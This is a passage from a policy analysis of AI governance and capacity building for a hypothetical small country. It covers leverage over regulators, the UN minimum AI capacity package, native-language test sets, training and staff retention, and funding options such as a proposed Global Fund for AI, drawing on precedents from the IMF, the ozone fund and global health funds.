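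Restricting market access is the closest match to the aviation rules. A large importer could refuse high-risk AI products from any country whose regulator failed its review. Developers in that country would have a reason to ask their government for better supervision, much as banks in listed countries did.

Computing power is easier to control than software, because few companies make the most advanced chips and the chips are physical objects. But existing export restrictions serve national security, so a state that lost its supply of chips after a bad AI review might reasonably suspect that the review was an excuse. The criteria would have to be public, and a government that corrected its faults would need a guaranteed way to get its supply back.

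Access to models could be offered as a reward as well as withheld as a penalty. Ho and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that sharing the development of frontier AI, or access to it, could encourage states to join a governance regime. A good review could also reassure developers that hesitate to export to countries with unsuitable rules, so the imagined country might benefit from passing even if there were no penalty for failing.

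Access to the newest model is a weaker reward when a free alternative exists. Open-weight models have been only months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, so a country without access could download a slightly less capable model. The difference might matter to a cybersecurity agency but not to most hospitals.

Withholding models could also hurt people who had no part in the violation, such as patients whose nurses lose their AI assistant because the police ministry failed a review. Restrictions should therefore apply to new systems in the area where supervision failed, and leave tested medical systems alone. Vanuatu's and Nauru's experience with banks also suggests monitoring companies' own decisions, since they may abandon a small market rather than pay for extra checks.

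### The countries that are hardest to press

The leading frontier developers are concentrated in the United States and China, so how these two governments supervise the most dangerous systems matters most to everyone else. The two governments also control much of what others might withhold to apply pressure. The United States in particular hosts most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters and strongly influences the supply of advanced chips.

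In aviation and finance, the pressure is greatest on countries that need access to the American or European market. With frontier AI, a country that worries about the risk often depends on the country that creates it. If the imagined country spends $20 million a year on AI products, that is all it can threaten to withhold from a developer, far less than the $3 billion in the earlier example.

A group of buyers could apply more pressure. If a developer had sales of $40 billion and a group of countries accounted for 10% of them, the group could threaten to withhold $4 billion. That would be enough to change the calculation if the home government cared about the company's losses as much as its own. But every member would have to give up the model, and each would be tempted to make an exception for its own hospitals or army. The home government could also retaliate with tariffs or cut off other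 technology.

Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, but noted that the major powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. That shared interest would raise *B*, the formula's term for a government's own benefit from complying. A serious accident could also raise *B*, as could better evidence that a rival's accident would cause damage at home. Rival governments might then accept a narrow review, such as one of whether a regulator can halt a dangerous training run, while still refusing inspections like those for nuclear material.

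Other countries could still make supervision a condition of large purchases. For example, a group of health ministries could agree to buy clinical AI only from developers whose home regulator had passed a published review, and give everyone two years' notice. Such conditions would affect the commercial models that the imagined country's nurses and police encounter every day, but would put little pressure on a secret military project.

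## Building skills, data, computing access and institutions

Reviewers can urge the imagined country's medicines agency to test AI products, but its two AI specialists still have to learn how to test them. They need test questions in the country's languages, time on suitable computers, and managers who act on the results. Outsiders could supply much of this within a year. It is harder to ensure that the agency can still do the work in five years, when the project has ended and one or both specialists may have left.

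### The UN's minimum package

In 2025, the United Nations Secretary-General proposed "minimum irreducible AI capacity" as a starting point for countries with almost no AI expertise. It has six parts: skills, computing power, data, models, a national strategy and international collaboration. Countries at the bottom of the UN's maturity tiers would use it to try out AI in public services, write better-informed laws and take part in international negotiations. The examples below show what it might mean in the imagined country.

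| Part | A modest first version | What it makes possible | What could stall it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Two testers at the medicines agency and trained nurses in each hospital | The agency checks products itself | A bank hires both testers |
| Computing power | A small university cluster and some rented time | Researchers test and adapt open models | Power cuts, or no money for repairs |
| Data | Real nursing questions in each language, with checked answers | Hospitals learn where the assistant is unsafe | Nobody updates the questions |
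| Models | Open-weight models that local staff can adapt | Tools for languages that suppliers neglect | The one person who maintains them leaves |
| National strategy | A few priorities, each with an official and a budget | Ministries share what they buy and learn | The strategy has no money attached |
| International collaboration | Membership of a network and a seat on one standards committee | Borrowed tests and some influence | A new delegate attends every meeting |

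The UN divides AI skills into building new models, adapting existing ones and using AI at work. The imagined country needs hardly anyone to build models, perhaps a few dozen people to adapt them, and thousands of nurses, teachers and officials who can use AI in their jobs. A programme that spends most of its money on a master's degree in machine learning would leave out nearly everyone who uses AI.

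According to the Secretary-General's report, the minimum is likely to be similar in size across countries at first. That seems right for a testing team, since a country of half a million people needs about as many testers as a country of 50 million. But the larger country has far more nurses to train, and a country with 40 languages needs many more sets of test questions than a country with two.

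The report also warns that many pilot projects can slow progress if nobody coordinates their expansion. A pilot in five hospitals may work because the supplier's engineer answers their calls. With 100 hospitals, the ministry needs a paid support desk, which the pilot's budget probably didn't include.

### Why a good tool can fail in a clinic

A country's capacity to absorb such a package determines how much it gains from it. When the UN released the scientific panel's first report, its technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said of AI that "the benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist."

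In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (2020), Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied how 11 clinics in Thailand used the company's AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The system had been very accurate in earlier tests. It could give a result during the visit, whereas patients had sometimes waited weeks for a specialist to read their photographs.

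In the clinics, however, the system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images because their quality was too poor to assess. Most clinics had no room that nurses could properly darken, so many photographs came out badly. Slow internet connections delayed the results and lengthened the queue. Patients with rejected images might have to see a specialist elsewhere, and some nurses discouraged people from taking part because the journey would be hard for them. A more accurate model would not have solved these problems, though better blinds might have improved the photographs.

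The same reasoning applies to the nurses' assistant in the imagined country. Suppose an answer helps a patient only if four things go right: the connection works (90% of the time), the assistant handles the language well (75%), the nurse knows how to check the answer (50%), and the clinic has the medicine or equipment to act on it (80%). If these are independent, the share of questions that lead to a benefit is

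0.90 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.27, or 27%.

A perfect internet connection would raise this to only 30%, while training that brought the third figure to 90% would raise it to 49%. A donor that specialises in broadband might still offer it, so the ministry should do this calculation before accepting.

The real failures would overlap, because the clinics with the worst connections probably also serve many speakers of the minority language. The true share would then be somewhat above 27%, but the order of priorities would probably be the same. The regulator has no term of its own in the formula, but its job is to keep the second figure from falling when the supplier replaces the model with a version nobody has tested in the local languages.

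### Using, adapting or building

The UN's scientific panel published its second thematic brief, on capacity building, just before the Barbados summit of November 2026. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the Panel said countries can gain AI capacity by using existing AI systems, running or adapting openly available models, or building their own. The Panel advised governments to choose based on the problem, their resources and their priorities.

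This advice is useful for a minister under pressure to announce a national model. According to the UN Innovation Network, the Panel found documented benefits from AI applications designed for specific tasks in health and agriculture, but considered the economy-wide effects of frontier models still uncertain. The imagined country could reasonably buy an assistant for its official language and adapt an open model for the minority language, without building anything from scratch.

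The Panel also concluded that data and their governance have the highest reuse value but currently receive the least investment. For example, a set of nursing questions with checked answers can test this year's assistant and every later version, while a computer chip loses much of its value within a few years. Data receive less investment because a minister gets more publicity from opening a data centre than from funding a set of test questions.

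Adapting a model costs much less than building one. The Panel thinks countries can do it for a modest sum with open models, rented computing and carefully chosen local data. A ministry that adapts a model would have to check its safeguards again, because further training can weaken them even when the new data are harmless, as Qi and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). The ministry would also become responsible for errors it could previously have blamed on the supplier.

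*UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) gives some of the brief's figures. About 24% of the world's population was still offline in 2026. From April to June, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South. Rich countries also have gaps in oversight. Among OECD members, 83% had a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% required a risk assessment before use.

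#### Making a test set with native speakers

The Panel recommends using evaluation sets made with native speakers to find gaps in performance between languages. Boechat adds that the tests should cover dialects. For the nurses' assistant, the medicines agency could start by collecting real questions in both languages from clinics, because questions translated from English would miss local names for illnesses and drugs.

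Two clinicians who speak the language would write down what a safe answer must contain, and a third would settle disagreements. The agency would need a separate set of harmful requests to test the safeguards. It should keep some questions secret so that developers cannot train on them.

The number of questions needed depends on how rare dangerous answers are. If the assistant gives a dangerous answer to 1 question in 100 in the minority language, the chance that a test of 300 questions produces none is about 5% (0.99 to the power of 300). If the rate in the official language is 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 74%. The agency would need 3,000 questions in the official language to reduce it to about 5%.

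One person spending two minutes on each answer could grade 3,000 answers in 100 hours. The agency could save time by testing the most dangerous topics first, such as doses for children, but the result would not estimate the error rate for all questions.

### The programmes on offer

The UN-backed network of national AI centres, founded in July 2026 at the World Trade Organization's headquarters in Geneva, is the newest source of help. It has nearly 30 centres and organisations in 19 countries, according to CGAIG's *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026). This is an insider's account, because CGAIG, an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, led much of the preparation for the network, including plans for its interim secretariat.

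Institutions from Brazil, Cambodia, China, Ethiopia, Germany, Guinea, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Vietnam and the African Union signed the cooperation framework at the launch. Several are from countries that would need help themselves, which should make the network's courses more practical. No American institution signed the framework at the launch.

Before the launch, 14 countries had nominated institutions, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*, so the membership has grown quickly. But the launch announcement set no budget or targets. Mehdi Snene of the UN's technology office wants the network to match available resources to real needs and produce measurable projects, rather than exist "merely for the sake of networking", according to CGAIG's *AI capacity building must turn global cooperation into measurable impact* (2026).

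| Provider | Programme | Published measure of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Network of AI centres | Courses, open computing and data, exchanges | 19 countries, nearly 30 centres |
| UNESCO | Training for judges, prosecutors and court staff | Participants from over 165 countries |
| UN Development Programme | Local Language Accelerators | Ten projects on four continents |
| ITU | AI Skills Coalition | A partnership for training |
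| China | Training and seminars for developing countries | 5,000 places over five years |

UNESCO's courses for judicial staff have the widest reach. ITU describes national and regional training, an open online course, and a toolkit on AI and the rule of law. A judge in the imagined country could take the online course next week. But the number of countries reached does not measure whether participants remember the training or use it, for example to question a flawed AI-generated report in court.

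UNDP's language projects support tools that digitise printed text, recognise speech and read text aloud, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing global digital cooperation and AI innovation across the UN system*. Projects are under way in Serbia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, among other places. They should leave behind tools that people can inspect. For example, an evaluator could measure how often a speech tool gets a patient's words wrong and how many clinics use it two years later.

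*New AI initiatives create 'window of opportunity' for developing countries* (Fu, 2026) reports that in Shanghai in July 2026, China pledged 5,000 training and seminar places, or 1,000 a year. If China divided them equally among 134 developing countries, each would get seven or eight a year. Eight good places a year for regulators would be a real gain for the imagined country, but eight seats at a two-day seminar would change very little.

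All these figures measure reach, which programmes need to record, but they cannot show whether public services improved. Most of the programmes are also too new to have lasting results.

### Courses, advisers and exchanges

The IMF has much longer experience of training officials and advising governments, which it calls capacity development. It works mainly with finance ministries, central banks, tax offices and statistical agencies. The IMF's *Capacity Development* lists its methods as resident advisers, regional centres, short visits, training, and peer learning among officials from different countries. According to the IMF (2022), about half of this work serves low-income developing countries, and over a quarter of recent spending went to fragile or conflict-affected states.

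The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reviewed the Fund's capacity-building work in 2022, using IMF monitoring data, earlier evaluations and country case studies. Its *Summary of Key Findings* concludes that the help had supported stronger institutions and skills across a wide range of countries and subjects. Recipients and donors were very positive about it, though people tend to be less critical of free advice.

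The evaluators found less evidence on two questions that matter in designing an AI programme. The IMF did not systematically assess the longer-term impact of its work, and it had done little to compare the cost-efficiency of different ways of delivering it. So after decades of experience, it still could not say with much confidence whether a government would gain more from one resident adviser or from 20 short courses.

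The review is more informative about what recipients valued. They wanted control over the subject and design of the help, and some wanted more follow-up after a project ended. They thought highly of the regional centres and of learning from peers, including "twinning", in which officials spend time attached to a similar institution abroad. The IMF had planned to expand these exchanges since 2013, but they were still not widespread in 2022.

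During the COVID-19 pandemic, the IMF quickly moved its work online. Officials and staff agreed that virtual help had some benefits but could not fully replace working in person. An AI body could answer the medicines agency's monthly questions by video call and save its travel budget for the first difficult product test.

Fragile states were harder to help. The IMF had wanted to devote a larger share of its effort to them since 2019, but the share barely changed between 2015 and 2021, partly because their governments had limited capacity to use the help. In one of three case studies, the IMF offered more help than the country could use. The imagined country would have the same problem if six agencies visited in one month, because meetings would take up its two AI specialists' time.

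#### Does training change how officials work?

A large randomised trial with police in the Indian state of Rajasthan gives stronger evidence that training can improve public services. Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues worked with the state police in 162 stations and randomly chose which stations received each of four reforms, including training in investigation methods and dealing with the public (*Can Institutions Be Reformed from Within?*, 2012).

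The researchers surveyed crime victims and the public, and sent people to police stations to try to report invented crimes. Training improved police work and victims' satisfaction. Rotating duties weekly with a guaranteed day off and placing community observers in stations had no reliable effect. Both reforms depended on continued cooperation from station heads, who often did not carry them out.

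Police work in Rajasthan differs too much from testing AI models for the size of the effect to carry over. The study's design could still be useful, because the researchers asked the public about the service instead of asking trainees whether they had enjoyed the course. The result also suggests choosing courses that officials can apply without first persuading their managers. For example, a nurse can start checking doses the morning after a course, but an inspector who has learned to test software needs a manager willing to pay for the test.

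#### How much freedom to give the people on the ground

An adviser in the country may see that a project needs to change, but headquarters has often set the project's targets a year earlier. Honig (2018), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, studied more than 9,000 aid agency development projects and found that tight control from headquarters was associated with worse results, especially in unpredictable countries.

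Honig gives the example of a youth training project that depends on one minister. A well-informed adviser senses that the minister is about to lose the job and brings career civil servants onto the steering committee. The adviser could not easily prove this hunch to headquarters, and a project manager judged by the number of young people trained would have little reason to act on it.

An earlier version of the study, *Letting the Driver Steer*, covered more than 14,000 projects by nine organisations. A relatively autonomous agency's project scores differed by only about 0.05 points on a six-point scale between countries one standard deviation more fragile than average and countries one standard deviation less fragile. Autonomy brought larger gains in fragile states and in work whose results are hard for outsiders to observe.

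The study relies mostly on agencies' ratings of their own projects, and an agency that trusts its staff might also rate their work generously. But generosity alone would not explain why autonomy mattered more in unstable places, unless the agency was also more generous there. Honig acknowledges that field staff given more freedom can misjudge a situation, favour their friends or pursue their own plans.

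An AI body could therefore control some tasks more tightly than others. Headquarters can specify and check the purchase of 50 computers, but it should give an adviser who is building up the medicines agency a goal, a budget and permission to change the plan. One American aid agency cut its standard project indicators from 500 to about 200, but reporting on a list that long could still take a two-person AI team much of its year.

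| Means of delivery | Best use for the medicines agency | Evidence | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short course | Teaching many nurses to check answers | Training improved police work in Rajasthan | Managers do not let trainees use the skill |
| Resident adviser | Setting up a testing team over a year or two | Honig's results favour giving advisers discretion | The adviser does the work instead of teaching it |
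| Staff exchange | Watching an experienced regulator decide a hard case | IMF recipients valued exchanges highly | Few places, and a small agency misses absent staff |
| Regional centre | Getting repeated help in a familiar language | IMF members rated their centres highly | Uneven funding and coverage |
| Shared computing | Running tests a few times a year | Little evidence on results so far | Users lack the skills or data to use it |

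The more a shared computing cluster is used, the less each hour of computing costs. Suppose a cluster costs $2 million a year to own and run and can supply 500,000 hours of chip time. If researchers in one small country use 100,000 hours, each hour costs $20, but if five countries together use 400,000, the cost falls to $5. The countries should still compare this with the price of renting, and agree in advance who goes first when everyone has the same deadline.

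Africa's first public-sector computing cluster dedicated to AI is at the University of Cape Town, according to Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity*. Speakers at the discussion it covers said African researchers paid far more for computing than researchers in developed countries. They also described the Masakhane community, which began building tools for African languages in 2019 with no initial funding. Its volunteers made considerable progress before anyone gave them a large computer, so a regional programme might benefit from funding groups like this first and asking them how much computing they need.

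### Keeping trained people

An agency can lose the benefit of even excellent training when the people who received it leave. If each of the medicines agency's two specialists has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that a given specialist is still there after five years is 0.8 to the power of five, or 33%. The chance that both have left is 45%. If the agency had trained five people, the chance that all of them had left would be 14%.

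A small agency cannot hire five AI specialists, but it could train three of its inspectors to run the standard tests and keep records detailed enough for a newcomer to repeat each test. An outside programme should repeat the training every year, ideally with local teachers, as the Council of Europe does in its work on cybercrime. If the training were offered only in the first year, later recruits would have none.

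Managers can also leave people in their jobs longer. Many civil services move officials every two or three years, sometimes to prevent corruption. According to the 2012 account of the Rajasthan trial, a freeze on transfers led to some improvement in police work. A ministry that doesn't want to freeze all transfers could exempt two technical posts from them.

Governments worry that people they pay to train will move abroad. The Secretary-General's report on AI capacity suggests incentives for graduates to stay and ways for experts abroad to help their home countries. Some governments require students to work in the country for a few years after a scholarship. This requirement is cheap, but it does little to make the jobs more attractive, and graduates may pay to be released from it or leave as soon as the period ends.

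The loss may also be smaller than it looks. In *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital* (2024), Abarcar and Theoharides found that when the United States made more visas available, the chance of working abroad led many more Filipinos to train as nurses. About nine additional nurses obtained licences for each one who emigrated.

However, Philippine nursing schools could expand quickly, whereas the imagined country's university has only a few people who can supervise AI research. Losing two of them could close the course, so the university has more reason to worry about losing teachers than graduates. Joint posts, in which a researcher spends part of the year abroad and part at home, might keep some of these teachers.

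Domestic demand for AI skills also matters. Boechat reports that Morocco aims to train and certify 200,000 people in AI by 2030 and create 50,000 direct and indirect jobs. Many of the other 150,000 people may use their skills in jobs they already have. But if Moroccan employers do not want those skills, trainees could end up working for foreign companies or not using their training at all.

### Suppliers and donors with their own priorities

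At a UN event in 2025, Cisco and Oracle were among the companies that committed to work with the future network on skills training for governments, universities and small businesses, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*. Companies know their products well and can train many people, but they also gain if those people later recommend their products.

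McNeil's complaint that wider adoption of AI will bring the big companies more customers is partly justified here. If the medicines agency's staff learn only on one company's tools, they may write purchasing rules that fit those tools. Free computing creates a similar problem if the agency's data and software work only on the provider's servers when the free period ends.

The agency could accept the offer on the condition that courses teach general methods and use systems from at least two suppliers, including one open system. It should keep its own copy of its test questions and results in a common format. Once a year, staff could try running a test on another supplier's system to find out how dependent the agency is on its current supplier before the contract comes up for renewal.

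The governments and aid agencies that fund this work also have preferences. The IMF evaluators noted that a fairly small number of donors provided much of the outside funding. They warned that writing an adviser's recommendations into loan conditions can create unrealistic timetables and weaken the government's trust in the adviser. A donor to an AI programme may prefer to fund a chatbot that the public can see over a less visible project on hospital records.

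The usual remedy is "country ownership", but that can mean only that a minister has signed a plan someone else wrote. A stricter test is whether the government can reject part of the offer and still get the rest. For example, the imagined country's health ministry might turn down a chatbot for patients and ask for help with the ministry's own error reports. If the donor then withdraws the whole offer, its main aim was probably to supply the chatbot.

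A single national list of needs would also help, provided that ministries write it before donors arrive. The new network could match offers against these lists, in line with Snene's idea of matching resources to needs, but it would need staff willing to tell a member when nobody has asked for the course it wants to offer.

### What to measure after one year and after five

The Secretary-General's report recommends an annual public report on any AI programmes a new fund supports, covering changes in AI capability, use and development outcomes. It also calls for independent evaluation during projects. An evaluator of the medicines agency's programme could make this more specific.

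| | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | How many deliberately planted faults staff find in a test product without help | How many the agency finds with whatever staff it then has |
| Data | Whether independent native speakers accept a sample of the answers | Whether the agency has updated the questions and others have used them |
| Computing | Who used it, for what, and how often it stood idle | Who paid for repairs and replacement |
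| Institution | Products tested and error reports answered | Permanent budget, and decisions that went against a supplier |
| Patients | Dangerous answers in the first hospitals, by language | Dangerous answers reaching patients across the country, by language |

Finding planted faults is probably the best single test of the staff's skill. An examiner could give them an assistant with ten known problems, such as stating a wrong dose in one dialect, and count how many they find. A course certificate would show only that they knew how to look for faults when they finished the course.

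The evaluator also needs a comparison group. Suppose 40 district health offices want the training and the programme can take 20 in its first year. Drawing lots would be a fair way to choose them. Both groups start out finding 30% of the planted faults. After a year, the trained offices find 60% and the waiting offices find 45%, because all the offices now have better testing software. The training has therefore added 15 percentage points, half the 30-point gain that a report on the trained offices alone would show.

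This comparison ends when the other offices are trained in the second year. The medicines agency is also a single organisation, so nobody can divide it into two groups. An international body could solve part of this problem because it works in many countries. If 30 governments with similar needs apply and it can help only ten a year, it could draw lots to decide the order in which they start. Thirty countries are too few to detect a small effect, but enough to tell whether a programme usually makes a large difference.

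Honig's results are a reason to keep the list of measures short and to have someone other than the adviser do the measuring. If the adviser's next contract depended on the number of products tested, the adviser would have a reason to steer the agency towards very simple products. After five years, the evaluators should also visit the countries where the programme ended early, since those governments may have lost interest or learned enough to carry on without it.

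## Paying for assistance

A return visit by evaluators to the medicines agency after five years is useful only if someone has paid the agency's testers in the meantime. The imagined country could cover part of their salaries, but the health ministry would have to take the money from clinics or medicines. The UN has proposed a Global Fund for AI, which would collect money from governments, foundations and companies and give it to the countries with the least AI capacity.

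### How the fund would work

The UN's advisory body recommended a fund in 2024, but governments did not agree to create one. In the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, they asked the Secretary-General only to develop voluntary financing options that took the recommendation into account. António Guterres replied in July 2025 with the United Nations report that also set out the minimum package and the maturity tiers.

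Guterres suggested an initial $1 billion to $3 billion for the fund. Over two to four years, the money would help a group of countries move up from the lowest tier, and perhaps help some in the tier above. Most of these countries would be least developed countries (those on the UN's official list of the poorest and most vulnerable economies), landlocked developing countries or small island states. The fund would close once it had met its goals.

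If the imagined country applied, an independent technical panel would assess its plan. A steering committee of donors, UN agencies, recipient representatives and others would guide the fund's decisions. Smaller donors and civil society could give their views through a separate advisory group.

Guterres left open how the fund would pay. It could give an ordinary grant for a budgeted plan, which he considers more predictable for the poorest countries. It could also withhold money until a country reached an agreed result. A ministry with no spare cash can hardly hire testers on the promise of a later payment, so the fund would probably have to pay salaries in advance and tie only a smaller sum to results.

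Under Guterres's proposal, contributions and decisions would be public, but the fund would report its spending only "in the aggregate". This would make the fund harder to judge, because an evaluator could not tell, for example, whether training an inspector cost $2,000 in one country and $20,000 in another.

### What donors had promised by the end of 2026

Guterres set a target of $3 billion, the top of the earlier range, in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* (February 2026). He said this was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true only for companies with annual revenue above $300 billion.

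*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists the fund among the initiatives Guterres announced in Geneva in July. But Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that ten days after the Geneva meeting, he was still promising to present recommendations for it soon. In late November, allAfrica still described the fund as his proposal. The Barbados summit that month urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity, but Xinhua reported no sums.

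By early December 2026, no donor appears to have publicly pledged money to the fund, and there is no sign that it has received any. Governments were nonetheless interested in AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that 128 of the 194 speeches in that autumn's General Debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier.

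An older, much smaller UN fund gives some idea of what donors have been willing to pay. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) reports $8.6 million in total commitments from the fund's launch in 2023 to March 2026, for work on AI governance, digital public services and open-source software. Guterres's target is about 350 times as large. The comparison is slightly unfair because the older fund mainly supports guidance, meetings and coordination, and has never tried to raise billions.

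### What the money could buy in one country

Guterres's report does not list the countries in each tier, so the least developed countries have to serve as a proxy for the lowest tier. There were 44 of them when the report came out. Dividing the proposed fund equally among them gives these amounts.

| Size of fund | Per country | Per country per year, over four years | Per country per year, over two years |
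|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $22.7 million | $5.7 million | $11.4 million |
| $3 billion | $68.2 million | $17.0 million | $34.1 million |

The costs below are rough assumptions for the imagined country. Real salaries and electricity prices vary a great deal.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small regulator | 12 staff at $40,000 each, plus $320,000 for offices, travel and outside tests | $0.8 million |
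| Training programme | 4,000 nurses, teachers and officials at $200 each | $0.8 million |
| Modest computing cluster | Purchase spread over its life, electricity and repairs | $2.0 million |
| Total | | $3.6 million |

Even the smallest amount in the first table, $5.7 million a year, would cover all three. Fees typically take about 8% of UN pooled funds, which would leave $5.2 million. After paying for all three, the country could still spend $1.6 million a year on test questions and other data.

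The margin disappears if the fund has to help more countries. The United Nations counts 92 states as least developed, landlocked developing or small island states. With $1 billion over four years, each would get $2.7 million a year, enough for the regulator and the training but only about half the cluster. If five countries shared a cluster, each would pay $0.4 million a year for it, and the total cost per country would fall to $2 million a year. This calculation supports the proposal for shared regional pools of AI chips that, Xinhua reports, participants made in Barbados.

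The fund could not pay for much basic infrastructure either. If 300 clinics each needed $50,000 of solar panels and internet equipment, the total cost would be $15 million, more than two and a half times the country's annual share of $5.7 million.

Dividing the money equally would also be strange, because each country's $5.7 million a year would come to about $570 per person in Tuvalu and 4 cents per person in Ethiopia. The fund could instead give each of the 44 countries a base of $2 million a year, since even a tiny state needs a few testers, and divide the rest by population. Out of $250 million a year, that would leave $162 million for about 1.1 billion people, or 15 cents each. Ethiopia would then get about $21 million a year and Tuvalu about $2 million.

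After four years, the imagined country would still need $3.6 million a year to keep everything running. The fund's exit plan therefore matters as much as its size. The government could pay a quarter of the regulator's salaries in the second year, half in the third and three-quarters in the fourth. If the government misses a payment, the fund learns early that the regulator may not last.

### Where the money could come from

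Guterres expects governments and foundations to provide the core funding. A government can contribute without waiting for the rest of the UN, but its parliament usually has to approve the budget. He also suggests several less conventional sources.

| Source | How it would work | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Technology transactions | Large platforms donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of relevant transactions | Each company |
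| Development-bank co-financing | Banks add loans to the fund's grants | The bank's board and the borrowing government, often with its parliament |
| Bonds | Investors pay now, and donors repay them over 10–20 years | Donor governments and parliaments, a treasury manager such as the World Bank, and investors |
| Debt relief | A creditor cancels debt if the country spends an agreed amount on AI | Each creditor involved and the debtor's finance ministry |

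**Technology transactions.** The proposed rates would raise $100 million to $500 million a year on $1 trillion of transactions. Guterres cites as a precedent the airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. But France and the other countries that adopted the charge made it compulsory. In 2010, a foundation linked to Unitaid began letting travellers add a small donation to their bookings, but it closed the scheme the next year after raising very little. A few large companies might give more readily than travellers did, but each would be tempted to let its rivals pay. Guterres also suggests voluntary contributions from cryptocurrency exchanges, which would have the same weakness.

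A development bank might add a $15 million loan to a $5 million grant. This could make sense for a data centre that charges its users. But a regulator earns little or nothing, so the imagined country would have to repay the loan from taxes. Countries in the lowest tiers also already find it hard to borrow. Development banks do have experience building infrastructure in these countries, experience that the new fund would lack.

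**Bonds** would let the fund spend future donations early. If donors promised $20 million a year for ten years and investors wanted 4% interest, the fund could raise about $162 million immediately. Donors would pay $200 million in total, so getting the money early would cost them $38 million. According to the United Nations, Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, nearly doubled its funding this way in the first five years of its bond programme.

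Bonds that donors repay over time suit vaccines well because a child vaccinated this year may be protected for decades. Guterres recommends AI bonds particularly for data centres, but the case for these is less convincing. The building and its power supply may last 20 years, but donors would still be paying for the first chips long after the data centre had replaced them. Spending early on teachers might be a better use of the money, since each could train others while donors were still repaying the bond.

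Suppose a creditor cancels $50 million of a country's debt, and in return the country agrees to spend $30 million on AI. The country saves $20 million if it would otherwise have repaid everything. But if it was so close to default that it would have repaid only $20 million, the deal costs it an extra $10 million. Its finance ministry should therefore compare the AI spending with the payments it would have made without the deal. Deals with several creditors are harder, because each may worry that its concession will help the country repay the others.

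Guterres also proposes combining grants with private investment in local AI companies. He expects this to work only after a country has the minimum package, so it would not help countries in the lowest tier get started.

### The ozone fund paid for a defined change

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991, helps developing countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Richer countries contribute roughly in proportion to their UN dues, and they agreed on $965 million for 2024–2026. Donors and recipients each have seven seats on the fund's executive committee. If the committee has to vote, a decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority of each group.

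The fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of complying with the treaty, meaning the extra costs that a country would not otherwise have had. For example, suppose a refrigerator factory needs $1.2 million of new equipment to stop using a banned chemical. It would have spent $300,000 on replacement machinery anyway, and the new process saves it $100,000. The incremental cost is

$1,200,000 − $300,000 − $100,000 = $800,000.

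If the factory had been using 60,000 kilograms of the chemical a year, the project would cost $13.33 per kilogram. In the 1990s, the committee set limits for different industries, including $15.21 per kilogram for commercial refrigeration, so this project would have qualified. Officials still argued about what counted as an extra cost, but both sides could calculate the figure in dispute.

The fund also pays for national ozone offices, which collect data, prepare rules and organise projects. Small countries may get as little as $60,000 a year, but they can keep applying for it. An office with steady funding can keep one knowledgeable official for a decade, which few short-term AI projects could do.

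In 2012, the consultancy ICF International evaluated the fund on behalf of the treaty's members and judged it effective and efficient overall. Developing countries had by then ended nearly all their reported production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of the banned chemicals. The treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members and the substitutes developed by companies also contributed to this result.

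Scientists can also check the results by measuring the air. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen although countries were reporting almost no production. A year later, Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40–60% of the rise to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. No comparable measurement can show whether a country's officials are able to test an AI model, so an AI fund would depend much more on reports and visits.

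### The health fund and payment for results

Guterres suggests an AI fund could copy parts of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion in over 100 countries since 2002. A national committee designs each country's programme, independent experts review it, and payments depend partly on reaching agreed targets.

The evidence on that last feature is weaker than Guterres's description suggests. *Performance-based Financing at the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria* (Fan, Duran and colleagues, 2013) covers 508 grants. Grants with better early ratings were more likely to receive any money in the second phase, but among the grants that received money, the rating had no detectable association with the amount. Outsiders also could not reproduce the ratings, because officials had used their own judgement and some of the data were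 not public.

This suggests that a manager had little reason to think good work would bring in more money, though it does not show that the grants failed to improve health. Fan and colleagues recommended tying part of the funding to a simple, independently measured result.

Gavi's experience shows why results should be measured independently. It paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported vaccinating. *Tracking Progress towards Universal Childhood Immunisation and the Impact of Global Initiatives* (Lim et al., 2008) compared these reports with household surveys. Governments had reported about 13.9 million additional children, while the surveys suggested 7.4 million. Gavi had paid about $290 million, roughly twice what the survey figures would have justified. Poor records may explain some of the difference, but the payments also gave governments a reason not to correct them.

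The health fund's finances show that pledged money may not arrive. The United States pledged $4.6 billion in late 2025 on condition that other donors give at least $2 for every $1 it gives, fundsforNGOs (2026) reports. Others would have to give $9.2 billion before the full American pledge was due. Earlier in 2025, the fund had cut existing grants by $1.43 billion because it could not count on receiving everything donors had promised. An AI fund should sign multi-year contracts for salaries only when it has the cash.

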